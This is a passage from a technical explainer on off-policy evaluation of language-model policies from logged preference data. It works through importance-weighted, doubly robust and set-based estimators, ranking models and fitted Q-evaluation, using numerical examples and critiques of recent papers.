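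$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(y^{(1)})\,z\big]=\sum_{y,\,y'}\mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,g(y,y')=\sum_{y,\,y'}\pi(y)\,\mu(y')\,g(y,y')=W(\pi;\mu)$$

The weight replaces the logging policy's probability for the first answer with the target policy's. The second answer should keep its logging probability because the logging policy is the opponent.

Since the same policy wrote both answers, their order carries no information. The analyst can swap them, treat $y^{(2)}$ as the target's answer and $y^{(1)}$ as the opponent's, and use the reversed label $1-z$. That gives a second estimate from the same record, and Xu and colleagues average the two:

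$$\hat W_{\mathrm{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\Big[w(y_i^{(1)})\,z_i+w(y_i^{(2)})\,(1-z_i)\Big]$$

Only one answer wins, so one of the two terms is always zero. The estimate is therefore half the average importance weight of the winning answers. In the example it is

$$\frac12\times\frac{390\times0.4+330\times1+280\times2.5}{1000}=\frac12\times1.186=0.593$$

Using both answers reduces the variance by more than half because whenever one term is positive, the other is zero, which makes the two negatively correlated. In the example, the variance per comparison is 0.720 if the analyst weights only first answers and 0.184 if they use both. With only first answers, they would need nearly four times as many comparisons for the same precision.

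As with numerical rewards, an accurate estimate requires accurate logging probabilities. If an analyst wrongly assumed that the logging policy gave the three answers equally often, the weights would be 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, and the estimate would be $\frac12(0.39\times0.6+0.33\times0.9+0.28\times1.5)=0.476$. The target would then seem to lose to a policy that it beats.

### The doubly robust estimator

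For comparisons, the doubly robust estimator's correction uses the preference model's errors in predicting the logged choices. With the pair in its original order, the error is $z-\hat g(y^{(1)},y^{(2)})$ and the weight is $w(y^{(1)})$. With the pair swapped, the error is $(1-z)-\hat g(y^{(2)},y^{(1)})$ and the weight is $w(y^{(2)})$. If the preference model is consistent about order, meaning that

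$$\hat g(y,y')=1-\hat g(y',y)$$

then the second error is just the first with its sign reversed. Averaging the two corrections gives the formula that Xu and colleagues use:

$$\hat W_{\mathrm{DR}}=\hat W_{\mathrm{DM}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w(y_i^{(1)})-w(y_i^{(2)})}{2}\,\Big[z_i-\hat g(y_i^{(1)},y_i^{(2)})\Big]$$

If people prefer the first answer more often than the model predicted, and the target gives that answer more often than the logging policy did, the correction raises the target's estimated win rate. If both answers have the same weight, the comparison adds no correction.

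With the constant model, the error is $+0.5$ when the first answer wins and $-0.5$ when the second does, so the correction is one quarter of the difference between the winner's weight and the loser's. Winners have an average weight of 1.186 and losers 0.814, so the correction is $0.372/4=0.093$. Adding it to the direct estimate of 0.5 gives 0.593.

With the true preference model and the wrong, uniform logging policy, the direct part is already 0.593. The errors $z-g$ average zero for every pair of answers, so multiplying them by the wrong weights does no harm on average, and the total stays at 0.593. When both are wrong, the estimate is off, though in this example by less than either of the simpler estimators with the same mistakes:

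| Preference model | Logging policy | Direct method | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Always 0.5 | True | 0.500 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| True | Uniform | 0.593 | 0.476 | 0.593 |
| Always 0.5 | Uniform | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.540 |

With the right weights, the correction also lowers the variance per comparison, from 0.184 for importance weighting to 0.070 for the doubly robust estimator with the constant model. The variance falls even though the constant model contains no information about people's preferences, because the estimator uses the fact that the logging policy beats itself exactly half the time. Replacing the constant with the true model lowers the variance only a little more, to 0.064.

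A model that always predicts 0.7 violates the condition about order, because it gives the first answer a 70 per cent chance of winning even when the two answers are swapped. Its direct estimate is 0.7 and the correction is still 0.093, so the result is 0.793 even with perfect weights. A language model acting as judge could cause a milder version of this error if it favours whichever answer comes first. The analyst can avoid the problem by averaging $\hat g(y,y')$ with $1-\hat g(y',y)$, or by computing the two corrections separately, each with the pair in its own order.

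### Why the bias is a product of two errors

Let $\hat w$ be the analyst's weights and $w$ the correct ones. The direct method misses the truth by the average of $w\,(g-\hat g)$ over the logged pairs. The correction adds back $\hat w\,(g-\hat g)$. What remains is

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat w(y^{(1)})-w(y^{(1)})\big)\big(g(y^{(1)},y^{(2)})-\hat g(y^{(1)},y^{(2)})\big)\Big]$$

If either bracket is always zero, so is the bias. In the last row of the table, the uniform assumption makes A's weight too large by 0.2, B's too small by 0.1 and C's too small by 1. The constant model overrates A by 0.11 and underrates B by 0.05 and C by 0.20. The bias is

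$$0.5(0.2)(-0.11)+0.3(-0.1)(0.05)+0.2(-1)(0.20)=-0.0525$$

Most of it comes from C, where both errors are largest.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the mean squared error. Let $\hat\mu$ be the estimated logging policy, and let $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ stand for the root-mean-square size of an error over the logged answers. Then

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\hat W_{\mathrm{DR}})=\mathrm{SEB}+O\!\Big(\tfrac1n\lVert\hat g-g\rVert\Big)+O\!\Big(\tfrac1n\Big\lVert\tfrac{\hat\mu}{\mu}-1\Big\rVert\Big)+O\!\Big(\Big\lVert\tfrac{\hat\mu}{\mu}-1\Big\rVert^2\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2\Big)$$

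SEB is the semiparametric efficiency bound, the smallest mean squared error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples without assuming a particular form for people's preferences or for the logging policy. It shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The next two terms are extra variance from errors in the preference model and in the estimate of the logging policy, and they also approach zero as the number of comparisons grows. The last term is the squared bias, which more comparisons reduce only if they improve the preference model or the estimate of the logging policy.

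The efficiency result follows from the same formula. If both errors go to zero and their product shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the estimator's error approaches the lower bound. Neither model has to be very accurate. With 10,000 comparisons, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, the product of two errors of 0.1 each. But an error of 0.1 in the preference model can pass directly into the direct method's estimate.

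In the example, the variance bound is $0.064/n$, which gives a standard error of 0.008 with 1,000 comparisons. Importance weighting has a standard error of 0.014. If the direct method were given the exact preference probabilities, its standard error would be below 0.003. This is lower than the bound because the bound assumes that those probabilities are unknown and must be estimated from the comparisons.

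The proof assumes that the analyst fitted the preference model and the logging policy on separate data. With a single data set, the analyst can get a similar guarantee by fitting on one part, evaluating on another, and exchanging the parts. The proof also assumes an upper limit on the importance weights, which is included in the constants of the formula above. Xu and colleagues' appendix shows that their bound on the bias grows in proportion to this limit. The largest weight is 2.5 in the example, but it was about 17,000 for the 200-token answer described earlier. A bound multiplied by such a large number is of little use for estimating a win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1.

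### How much data the weights leave

The effective sample size, which came up briefly in the thumbs-up example, is the usual measure of how much information survives the weighting:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ equals $n$ when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. In large samples, the share $n_{\mathrm{eff}}/n$ converges to $(\mathbb{E}[w])^2/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) proves for a type of survey weight. Correct importance weights average 1, so the share is $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. In the example, this is $1/1.63$, so 1,000 comparisons give an effective sample size of 613.

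The problem can be far worse with language models. The weight of a whole answer is a product of many token ratios, so a normal distribution is a natural rough model for its logarithm. If the log weights have variance 4, an answer one standard deviation above the middle has about 7 times the median weight. $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is then $e^4\approx55$, which reduces the effective sample size to about 1.8 per cent of the data, or about 180 for 10,000 comparisons.

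That calculation covers the case in which only the target's answer needs a weight. If the analyst wants the win rate against some other opponent $\rho$, the opponent's answer needs one too:

$$w(y^{(1)},y^{(2)})=\frac{\pi(y^{(1)})}{\mu(y^{(1)})}\cdot\frac{\rho(y^{(2)})}{\mu(y^{(2)})}$$

The second ratio cancels only when the opponent is the policy that wrote the second answer. Otherwise, if the two weights are independent, the variances of their logs add. *Importance sampling squared for Bayesian inference in latent variable models* (2013) derives the rule that independent log-normal noise with log variance $\sigma^2$ divides the effective sample size by $e^{\sigma^2}$. If both variances are 4, the effective sample size falls to $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03 per cent, of the original, which leaves about 3 comparisons out of 10,000. Xu and colleagues avoid this loss by choosing the logging policy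 as the opponent.

The formula is only a rule of thumb. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) show that its derivation relies on several approximations and argue that the result can be too high or too low. It never falls below 1, even if the true variance is infinite, and it never exceeds $n$, although a well-designed weighted sample can give a more precise estimate than an unweighted one of the same size. It also ignores what the analyst is averaging, so the same weights can work well for one quantity and badly for another.

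In the worked example, the formula gives 613 whichever estimator the analyst picks. But the 1,000 logged comparisons give the same variance as a simple average of about 340 fresh comparisons between the target and logging policies if the analyst weights only first answers, 1,310 if they use both answers, and 3,800 with the doubly robust estimator and the right models. Logged comparisons can be more informative than fresh ones here because the two policies are similar and the estimator starts from the known value of one half. These gains are only a factor of a few, so they can't make up for weights that waste 98 per cent of the data.

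Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, measured how fast the effective sample size falls when the target policy is best-of-N sampling. In this common method, a model writes $N$ answers and a scoring function keeps the highest-scoring one. An answer's importance weight then depends only on its rank. If it outscores a share $F$ of the model's answers, and exact repeats are rare, its weight is $N F^{N-1}$. An analyst can estimate $F$ by drawing more answers and scoring them. This doesn't require token probabilities, which helps with commercial models that don't reveal them. With $N=256$, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 20, while one at the 90th percentile has a weight near zero.

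On 3,973 mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with one logged answer per problem and correctness as the reward, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 at $N=1$ to about 25 at $N=256$. At $N=256$, the doubly robust estimator's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true accuracy in only 75 to 90 per cent of 500 repetitions, depending on the model and the scoring function. The direct method's intervals never contained it, but its root-mean-square error was smaller in all six combinations of model and scoring function, ranging from 0.013 to 0.097, against 0.040 to 0.102 for the doubly robust estimator. With so few effective observations, the doubly robust correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. An analyst who wants only the closest estimate might reasonably skip the correction in such a case, but would have no reliable way to measure the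 estimate's error.

### The test on film reviews

Xu and colleagues tested double robustness for comparisons on a task where they knew the true preferences. Their logging policy was GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. It generated two continuations from the first five words of a review, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each one was. The researchers converted these scores into Bradley–Terry rewards and drew preference labels at random from the resulting probabilities. They then trained a target policy on these labels with DPO. They generated one continuation from each policy for 25,000 other prompts and found that the target's true win rate was 0.681.

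One experiment tested the doubly robust estimator with every combination of a right or wrong preference model and a right or wrong logging policy, averaging over 500 simulations. The right preference model was the classifier that had produced the labels, and the wrong one was a random number between 0 and 1. The right logging policy was the fine-tuned model, and the wrong one was the same model before fine-tuning. When both were wrong, the error was by far the largest and hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. When either was right, the error was much smaller at moderately large sample sizes, and when both were right, it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

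The researchers repeated the test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. Taking square roots of the mean squared errors they report puts the results on the same scale as a win rate:

| Comparisons | Both right | Only preference model wrong | Only logging policy wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.515 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.137 | 0.146 | 0.263 |
| 2,000 | 0.026 | 0.129 | 0.116 | 0.208 |
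| 3,000 | 0.020 | 0.129 | 0.092 | 0.214 |

The ordering at 3,000 comparisons fits the theory, but the errors with one wrong model are still large. For comparison, guessing 0.5 in the test with the smaller model would have given an error of 0.181.

The error in the column for a wrong preference model also departs from the theory. With the right logging policy, it should keep shrinking as data accumulate, but it stalls at 0.129. The most likely reason is that the researchers clipped the importance weights, replacing any weight above a limit with the limit itself. The limit was 100 with the right logging policy and 40 with the wrong one. Clipping keeps a few very large weights from dominating the estimate, but the clipped weights are no longer correct. In the example with answers A, B and C, limiting C's weight to 1.5 would lower the doubly robust estimate with the constant preference model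 from 0.593 to 0.553, and more data would not correct this. Clipping causes no bias when the preference model is right, because its errors still average zero. This is consistent with the steady fall in error in the column where only the logging policy is wrong.

The test is better evidence that the algebra is correct than that the estimator will perform well in practice. Developers never have the exact preference probabilities, and few would use random numbers instead. Those random numbers average one half in either order, so they behave like the constant model in the worked example with noise added. Xu and colleagues didn't test the more usual case, in which the preference model and the estimated logging policy are both somewhat wrong. They name high variance as a limitation when the target and logging policies differ substantially, and say that clipping only partly solves it. They also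 use the estimator as a training objective, which raises further problems because the target policy changes during training.

### When the pair comes from two different models

Swapping the answers works only because one policy wrote both. Suppose instead that $\mu$ writes the first answer and the second comes from another model, $\nu$, which gives A, B and C equally often. The target's true win rate is 0.593 against $\mu$ and 0.547 against $\nu$. An analyst who assumes that $\mu$ wrote both answers and applies the importance-weighting formula gets 0.683, which is higher than either true win rate.

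Correct weights for each answer don't fully solve the problem, because the weighted first answers estimate the win rate against $\nu$, while the weighted second answers estimate it against $\mu$. The average of the two estimates, 0.570, is the win rate against an opponent chosen from the two models by coin toss. The doubly robust formula with the true preference model also gives 0.570, since its direct part treats both logged answers as opponents.

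The remedy is to choose one opponent and use each comparison once. For the win rate against $\nu$, Schweisthal and colleagues give a doubly robust estimator that amounts to

$$\hat W(\pi;\nu)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_i^{(2)})\big]+\frac{\pi(y_i^{(1)})}{\mu(y_i^{(1)})}\Big[z_i-\hat g(y_i^{(1)},y_i^{(2)})\Big]\Big\}$$

This estimator needs the probabilities of $\mu$ but not those of $\nu$, because the logged second answers are already samples from the opponent. It also requires a record of which model wrote which answer, and it loses the variance reduction from using every comparison in both directions.

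Estimation is harder when one answer in a pair depends on the other. Developers might show raters the best and worst of several drafts, or discard pairs in which the two answers are the same. Discarding these duplicates changes the estimates, even though nobody learns anything from comparing an answer with itself. In the worked example, it removes 380 of the 1,000 comparisons, and of the 620 that remain, A wins 140, B 240 and C 240. Half the average weight of the winners rises from 0.593 to 0.723. The doubly robust estimator with the true preference model gives 0.569, because removing duplicates also changes how often each answer appears as the opponent.

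An analyst who knows the rule can correct for it. Multiplying 0.723 by the 62 per cent of pairs that were kept gives 0.448. The target and the logging policy would give the same answer 29 per cent of the time, and the target wins half of those cases, which adds 0.145 and brings the estimate back to 0.593. The analyst can't make this correction if nobody recorded how the pairs were chosen. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that the correct weight then depends on the joint probability of the two answers, which can't be determined from separate samples of each model.

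## What changes when people rank several answers?

People who judge language models often rank several answers to a prompt. Bhargava and colleagues first formulated off-policy evaluation for such rankings. An earlier paper with a similar title, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, covered feedback on sequences of actions. Researchers had also used logged clicks to evaluate search and recommendation lists, but in that work the logging policy affected only the order of the items. With ranked answers, it also determines which answers people see.

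### Ranked lists and a policy's value

Each prompt has $L$ candidate answers, and a policy puts $K$ of them in a list. It draws the first answer according to its usual probabilities, removes that answer, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws again. The probability of the list $\mathbf y=(y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(K)})$ is therefore

$$\pi(\mathbf y)=\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\pi(y^{(i)})}{1-\sum_{j<i}\pi(y^{(j)})}$$

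A person then ranks the same $K$ answers. The policy scores 1 if its first answer is also the person's first, and 0 otherwise. Its value is its average score, which is the chance that people prefer its first answer to all the others in its list. If the target policy had written the logged lists, the analyst could estimate this value by counting the matches.

The three-answer example from the previous section shows how this differs from a win rate. Answers A, B and C have strengths 1, 2 and 4. The logging policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With $K=2$, the target's value is 0.539 and the logging policy's is 0.461, whereas the target's win rate against the logging policy is 0.593.

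### The Plackett–Luce model

To predict how people will rank a list, Bhargava and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from the whole list, then a favourite from what is left, and so on, each time choosing an answer with probability proportional to its strength:

$$P\big(y^{(1)}\succ\dots\succ y^{(K)}\big)=\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{\exp r(y^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}\exp r(y^{(j)})}$$

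In the example, the chance of the ranking C, B, A is $\tfrac47\times\tfrac23=0.38$. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. As with Bradley–Terry, choice theory provides a justification: rankings follow this model if a rater perceives each reward with independent Gumbel noise and sorts the results. The policy's own lists follow the same formula, with its answer probabilities in place of the strengths.

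The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the odds between two answers don't depend on what else is in the list. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics find this assumption too restrictive, and that people often use it anyway because it keeps the mathematics simple. Suppose raters are evenly split between a short answer and a detailed one, and a developer adds a near copy of the detailed answer. If all three answers have equal strength in the model, the short answer's predicted share of first places falls from one half to one third. But the raters who liked the short answer have no reason to switch, and the two detailed answers would split the other half. Lists of answers from a single language model are likely to contain such near copies.

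An analyst can fit the reward model to whole rankings or split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of seven answers gives 21 pairs, but they aren't independent evidence. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both approaches converge to the true reward if that reward is a linear function of known features and the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. It also proves that fitting whole rankings is more efficient in large samples under these conditions. The analyst can also use only the top choice. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, analyses its participants' rankings of models once by top choice and once by full order.

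### From ordered lists to unordered sets

The direct method needs little change. The analyst fits the reward model to the logged rankings, draws lists from the target policy, and averages the predicted chance that the first answer is the favourite. Importance weighting multiplies each logged match by the ratio of the target policy's probability of producing the whole list to the logging policy's. The doubly robust estimator combines these two methods as before.

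List weights vary more than they need to. A person's favourite depends on which answers they see, and the model assumes that it doesn't depend on the order in which the policy listed them. The logged order is then one random draw among several that could have gone with the same judgement, and the analyst can average over all of them. Let $S$ be the unordered set of answers in the list, $y^\star$ the person's favourite, and $\mu(S)$ the total probability of all the lists that contain exactly those answers. Given $S$ and $y^\star$, the average of the list-weighted score is

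$$\sum_{\mathbf y\,\in\,\text{orders of }S,\;y^{(1)}=y^\star}\frac{\mu(\mathbf y)}{\mu(S)}\cdot\frac{\pi(\mathbf y)}{\mu(\mathbf y)}=\frac{\pi(S)}{\mu(S)}\;\pi\big(y^\star\text{ first}\mid S\big)$$

The logging policy's list probabilities cancel, leaving a weight for the set multiplied by the chance that the target policy would have listed the person's favourite first, given that it produced this set. Bhargava and colleagues call the resulting estimator SetIPS and its doubly robust version SetDR. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, replacing a random quantity with its conditional average never changes the mean or raises the variance. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, averaged over orders in the same way for a different purpose, and found that their estimator was a special case of one from survey statistics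 that Murthy published in 1957.

In the example there are six possible lists but only three sets:

| List | Logging probability | Target probability | List weight | Set weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| B, A | 0.214 | 0.086 | 0.4 | 0.3125 |
| A, C | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1 |
| C, A | 0.125 | 0.200 | 1.6 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.086 | 0.214 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| C, B | 0.075 | 0.300 | 4 | 3.2 |

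List weights run from 0.25 to 4, and set weights run from 0.3125 to 3.2. Each set weight is an average of its list weights, so it can't be more extreme than they are. The narrower range raises the effective sample size for 1,000 records only slightly, from 457 to 495. The variance per record falls much more, from 0.99 to 0.30, mostly because a probability replaces an all-or-nothing match.

When $K=L$, every list contains all the candidates, so both policies produce the same set with probability 1 and the set weight is always 1. The estimate is then the target's average probability of giving people's favourite answer first. It needs no correction for the logging policy because people have ranked every answer that any policy could give. List weights, however, still range from 0.25 to 4 in the example with $K=3$, because the third answer is whatever remains after the first two.

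The argument fails if raters favour whichever answer they see first. A rater who always kept the policy's first answer on top would give every policy a value of 1. Showing the answers in random order would prevent this.

The formula that Bhargava and colleagues print for SetIPS also contains an error. It computes the chance that an answer came first by dividing the answer's probability by the total probability of the answers in the set. For C in the set of B and C, this gives $0.5/0.8=0.625$. The correct value, from the list probabilities in the table, is $0.300/(0.300+0.214)=0.583$. The formula ignores the probability of drawing the rest of the list. After drawing C, the target draws B next with probability 0.6, but after drawing B, it draws C next with probability 0.71. Kool and colleagues warn in a footnote against restricting the calculation to the set in this way.

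The shortcut is generally right only when $K=L$. In the example with $K=2$, the printed estimator averages 0.569 instead of 0.539, however many records there are. SetDR as printed has the same error, even with a perfect reward model and perfect weights. Dividing the list probabilities by the set probability, as in the derivation above, corrects both estimators.

### How the estimators performed

Bhargava and colleagues first tested the estimators on artificial problems with $L=7$ candidates, which allow up to 5,040 different lists. They randomly generated the true reward and the features of prompts and answers. The logging policy was a noisy version of the true reward, so it tended to favour good answers. Each of the five target policies was a noisy version of the logging policy. By default, they used lists of two answers and 3,000 logged records. They averaged the absolute error of the estimated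 values over 50 runs.

With a correctly specified reward model, SetDR was the most accurate and the ordinary doubly robust estimator came second. Plain importance weighting was worst at $K=L$, where SetIPS did well.

The researchers then misspecified the reward model by adding noise to its features. As the noise grew, the direct method became less accurate than the importance-weighting estimators, while the doubly robust estimators were less affected. With the noise fixed at a moderate level, the direct method performed worst at every list length, and SetIPS was second best for lists of more than four answers.

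A developer choosing between models may care only about their order. The researchers counted how many pairs of target policies each estimator put in the wrong order. The direct method was among the best when the reward model was correct, and SetDR was among the best throughout. A biased estimator can still rank policies well if its errors are similar for all of them.

The second test used Nectar, a public data set with seven answers per prompt from various language models. The researchers took 500 prompts and calculated how probable each answer was under two other models, Phi-3 and Llama 3. They treated Phi-3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures of the two, from pure Phi-3 to pure Llama 3. Pure Llama 3 was the hardest case because it was furthest from the logging policy.

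| Test | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, correct reward model | SetDR | Doubly robust | Importance weighting, at $K=L$ |
| Nectar, $K>2$ | SetIPS | Doubly robust and SetDR, almost identical | Importance weighting |

For $K=2$ on Nectar, the direct method did well and importance weighting was again the worst. Bhargava and colleagues explain that the best two answers to most prompts were almost equally good, so the chance that people preferred the first was close to one half. A constant guess of 0.5 would have been accurate, and the importance weights only added noise. The direct method's success is therefore weak evidence that its reward model was accurate, since the model had to fit 768 features from 500 prompts.

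The Nectar results support using sets over lists, since plain importance weighting came last at every list length. However, the test was much easier than evaluating a new language model. Neither Phi-3 nor Llama 3 wrote the answers, and both could choose only from the seven provided, so Llama 3 could never produce an answer missing from the data. Nectar's preferences also come from AI feedback instead of human judgements, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*.

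If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, the formula's error also affects the SetIPS and SetDR results in both tests whenever $K$ is less than 7. Both estimators did well, which suggests that any such error was small compared with the noise in the other estimators, or that the code used the right probabilities.

### A policy that competes only with itself

*OTROPE* credits Bhargava and colleagues with formulating the evaluation problem but objects that they evaluate preference rankings rather than the quality of the answers. Under their definition, a policy's value depends on how its first answer compares with its own other answers, so improving all of its answers by the same amount leaves its value unchanged.

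For lists of two, the formula for list probabilities gives the chance that $y$ came first, given that the policy listed $y$ and $y'$:

$$\pi\big(y\text{ first}\mid\{y,y'\}\big)=\frac{1-\pi(y')}{\big(1-\pi(y)\big)+\big(1-\pi(y')\big)}$$

If both answers are improbable, this is close to one half, even if one is a hundred times more probable than the other. The two orders are then almost equally likely, so the first answer is the better one about half the time. If no answer has a probability above $\varepsilon$, the value is within $\varepsilon/(4-2\varepsilon)$ of one half. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, every policy has a value between 0.4975 and 0.5025, whatever people think of its answers. For a longer list of $K$ answers, the limit is $1/K$.

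A bad policy can therefore score higher than a good one. Suppose one policy gives a mediocre answer of strength 1 with probability 0.98 and two terrible answers of strength 0.1 with probability 0.01 each. Its value is 0.89, because its usual answer nearly always comes first and easily beats the terrible one that follows. A second policy chooses evenly among 1,000 excellent answers of strength 10 and has a value of exactly 0.5. In a direct comparison, people would prefer the second policy's answer 91 per cent of the time.

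Open-ended text is close to the case with very many improbable answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure a model's branching factor, the effective number of tokens it chooses among at each step. With a branching factor of $B$, there are effectively $B^m$ answers of $m$ tokens. In tests on story writing, the factor was 2.17 for models trained with either DPO or PPO, which gives more than $10^{33}$ possible stories of 100 tokens. Even 1.23, their figure for two reasoning models on science and mathematics exam questions, gives about a billion answers of that length. These figures are averages, so a particular question may still have a single likely answer. A model asked for the capital of France may well say "Paris" almost every time. The other answers in its list are then its rare mistakes, and a high value shows only that they are worse than its usual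 answer.

Bhargava and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the $L$ most frequent answers to each prompt and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. With seven candidates, the probabilities are large enough for values to differ. The result then describes how a policy chooses from a short list, which a model that writes its own replies may almost never do in normal use. The method suits a customer-service tool that picks from seven approved replies, especially if people rank all seven, because the value is then the chance that the tool picks people's favourite. In the three-answer example with $K=3$, that chance is 0.40 for the target policy and 0.27 for the logging policy.

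The printed SetIPS formula behaves differently on open text because it uses the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, which can be very large even when both probabilities are tiny. It would measure roughly how often people prefer the answer to which the policy gives a higher probability. This doesn't collapse to one half, but it doesn't measure quality either. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by at most one, so a policy would tend to score well wherever people preferred the shorter answer.

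For free text, a win rate against the same opponent for every target policy is more informative, as in Xu and colleagues' comparison with the logging policy. The analyst doesn't need new data for this. Two long answers to the same prompt are almost never identical, so it hardly matters whether the logging policy drew them with or without replacement.

The win rate also makes better use of the data, since only one answer in each pair needs a weight. The value of Bhargava and colleagues requires weights for both. When the answers are improbable, the weight for a set is almost exactly the product of its two answers' weights, so using sets no longer makes the weights less extreme. In the earlier calculation with log weights of variance 4, needing a second weight cut the effective sample size from 1.8 per cent of the data to 0.03 per cent, and the value being estimated is already known to be close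 to one half.

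## How are policies evaluated when they act over many steps?

The estimators described so far assume that each prompt is drawn independently and that an answer has no effect on later prompts. They don't suit a tutoring program whose hint on one problem affects how the student handles the next, or an AI agent whose first command changes the files it works on later. Evaluating such policies requires a framework that models how actions affect later situations.

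### States, transitions and values

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. At each step $h$, the policy chooses an action $a$ based on the state $s$, which holds everything relevant about the situation. The policy receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $h$, $s$ and $a$. The number of steps, $H$, is the horizon, and the full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A policy's value is the expected sum of its rewards over a trajectory.

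The Q-function gives the expected sum from one step onwards if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_{h+1}^{\pi}(s',a')\Big],\qquad Q_{H+1}^{\pi}=0$$

As an example, suppose a tutoring program sets two problems and, for each, either gives a hint or shows the full solution:

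| Situation | Reward for a hint | Reward for the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Problem 2, student confident | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Problem 2, student stuck | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A student is confident on problem 2 with probability 0.7 after getting a hint on problem 1, and with probability 0.4 after seeing the solution. The target policy gives a hint on problem 1, then gives confident students another hint and shows stuck students the solution. Its value is $0.3+0.7\times1.0+0.3\times0.5=1.15$.

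### Why importance weights fail over a long horizon

A trajectory's importance weight is the product of the ratios between the two policies' action probabilities at each step. The transition probabilities cancel because both policies face the same environment. If the logging policy in the example chose by coin toss, a trajectory has weight $2\times2=4$ when both logged actions match the target's and zero otherwise, so three quarters of the data contribute nothing. With 12 problems instead of two, one trajectory in 4,096 would match the target's actions at every step, and a data set of 1,000 would probably contain none.

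Importance sampling works better when the target policy also acts at random, but it still degrades quickly as steps are added. If the target policy picks one of two actions 80 per cent of the time and the logging policy picks each half the time, every step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.36. After 12 steps, the effective sample size is 2.5 per cent of the data. After 300 steps, the average squared weight is about $10^{40}$. Li and colleagues note that in the worst case the error of importance sampling grows exponentially with the horizon.

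Per-decision importance sampling reduces this difficulty by weighting each reward only for the actions up to that point. The reward for problem 1 then needs a weight of 2 instead of 4. Rewards near the end of a trajectory still need nearly the whole product.

### Working backwards from the last step

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product by estimating the Q-function one step at a time. The analyst first fits a regression that predicts the last step's reward from the state and action. For each earlier step, they fit another regression to the logged transitions $(s,a,s')$, using the label

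$$\hat r_h(s,a)+\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q_{h+1}(s',a')$$

In the example, a logged student who got a hint on problem 1 and was then confident receives the label $0.3+1.0=1.3$. A student who got a hint and was then stuck receives $0.3+0.5=0.8$. With 70 per cent of these students confident and 30 per cent stuck, the regression gives 1.15, the correct value.

The labels use what the target policy would do on problem 2, regardless of what the logging policy did. Half of the trajectories therefore help to estimate the value of a first hint, however many problems follow. The analyst also doesn't need to know the logging policy's probabilities, but errors in each regression carry over to the next one fitted.

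The gain depends on different trajectories passing through the same or similar states. If a language model's state is all the text so far, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. The target policy's chance of reaching a state, divided by the logging policy's, is then the same product of ratios as before. Fitted Q-evaluation can still help, but only if the regression correctly treats different texts as similar.

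### Fitted Q-evaluation with comparisons

Li and colleagues combine this procedure with rewards learned from people's choices. Their method uses two data sets for each step. The first contains transitions from an unknown logging policy, without rewards. The second contains the three-way choices described earlier, between two state-action pairs and the zero-reward anchor. These pairs may come from a source other than the logging policy, such as a pretrained model.

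Working backward from the last step, the algorithm fits a neural network to each step's choices and shifts its scores so that the anchor scores zero. It then fits a second network to the transitions, using the label above with the fitted reward in place of an observed one.

After the first step's regression, it averages $\hat Q_1$ over the starting states and the target policy's first actions.

The choices have to span different states. If people only compared actions within the same state, the data would leave a separate constant undetermined for each state. These constants cancel in single-step problems because every policy faces the same prompts, but over many steps, policies affect which states they reach. A policy that steered students towards states with large constants would look better than it is. Li and colleagues assume people compare pairs from different states, which leaves only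 one undetermined constant per step, and the anchor removes it.

### The error bound

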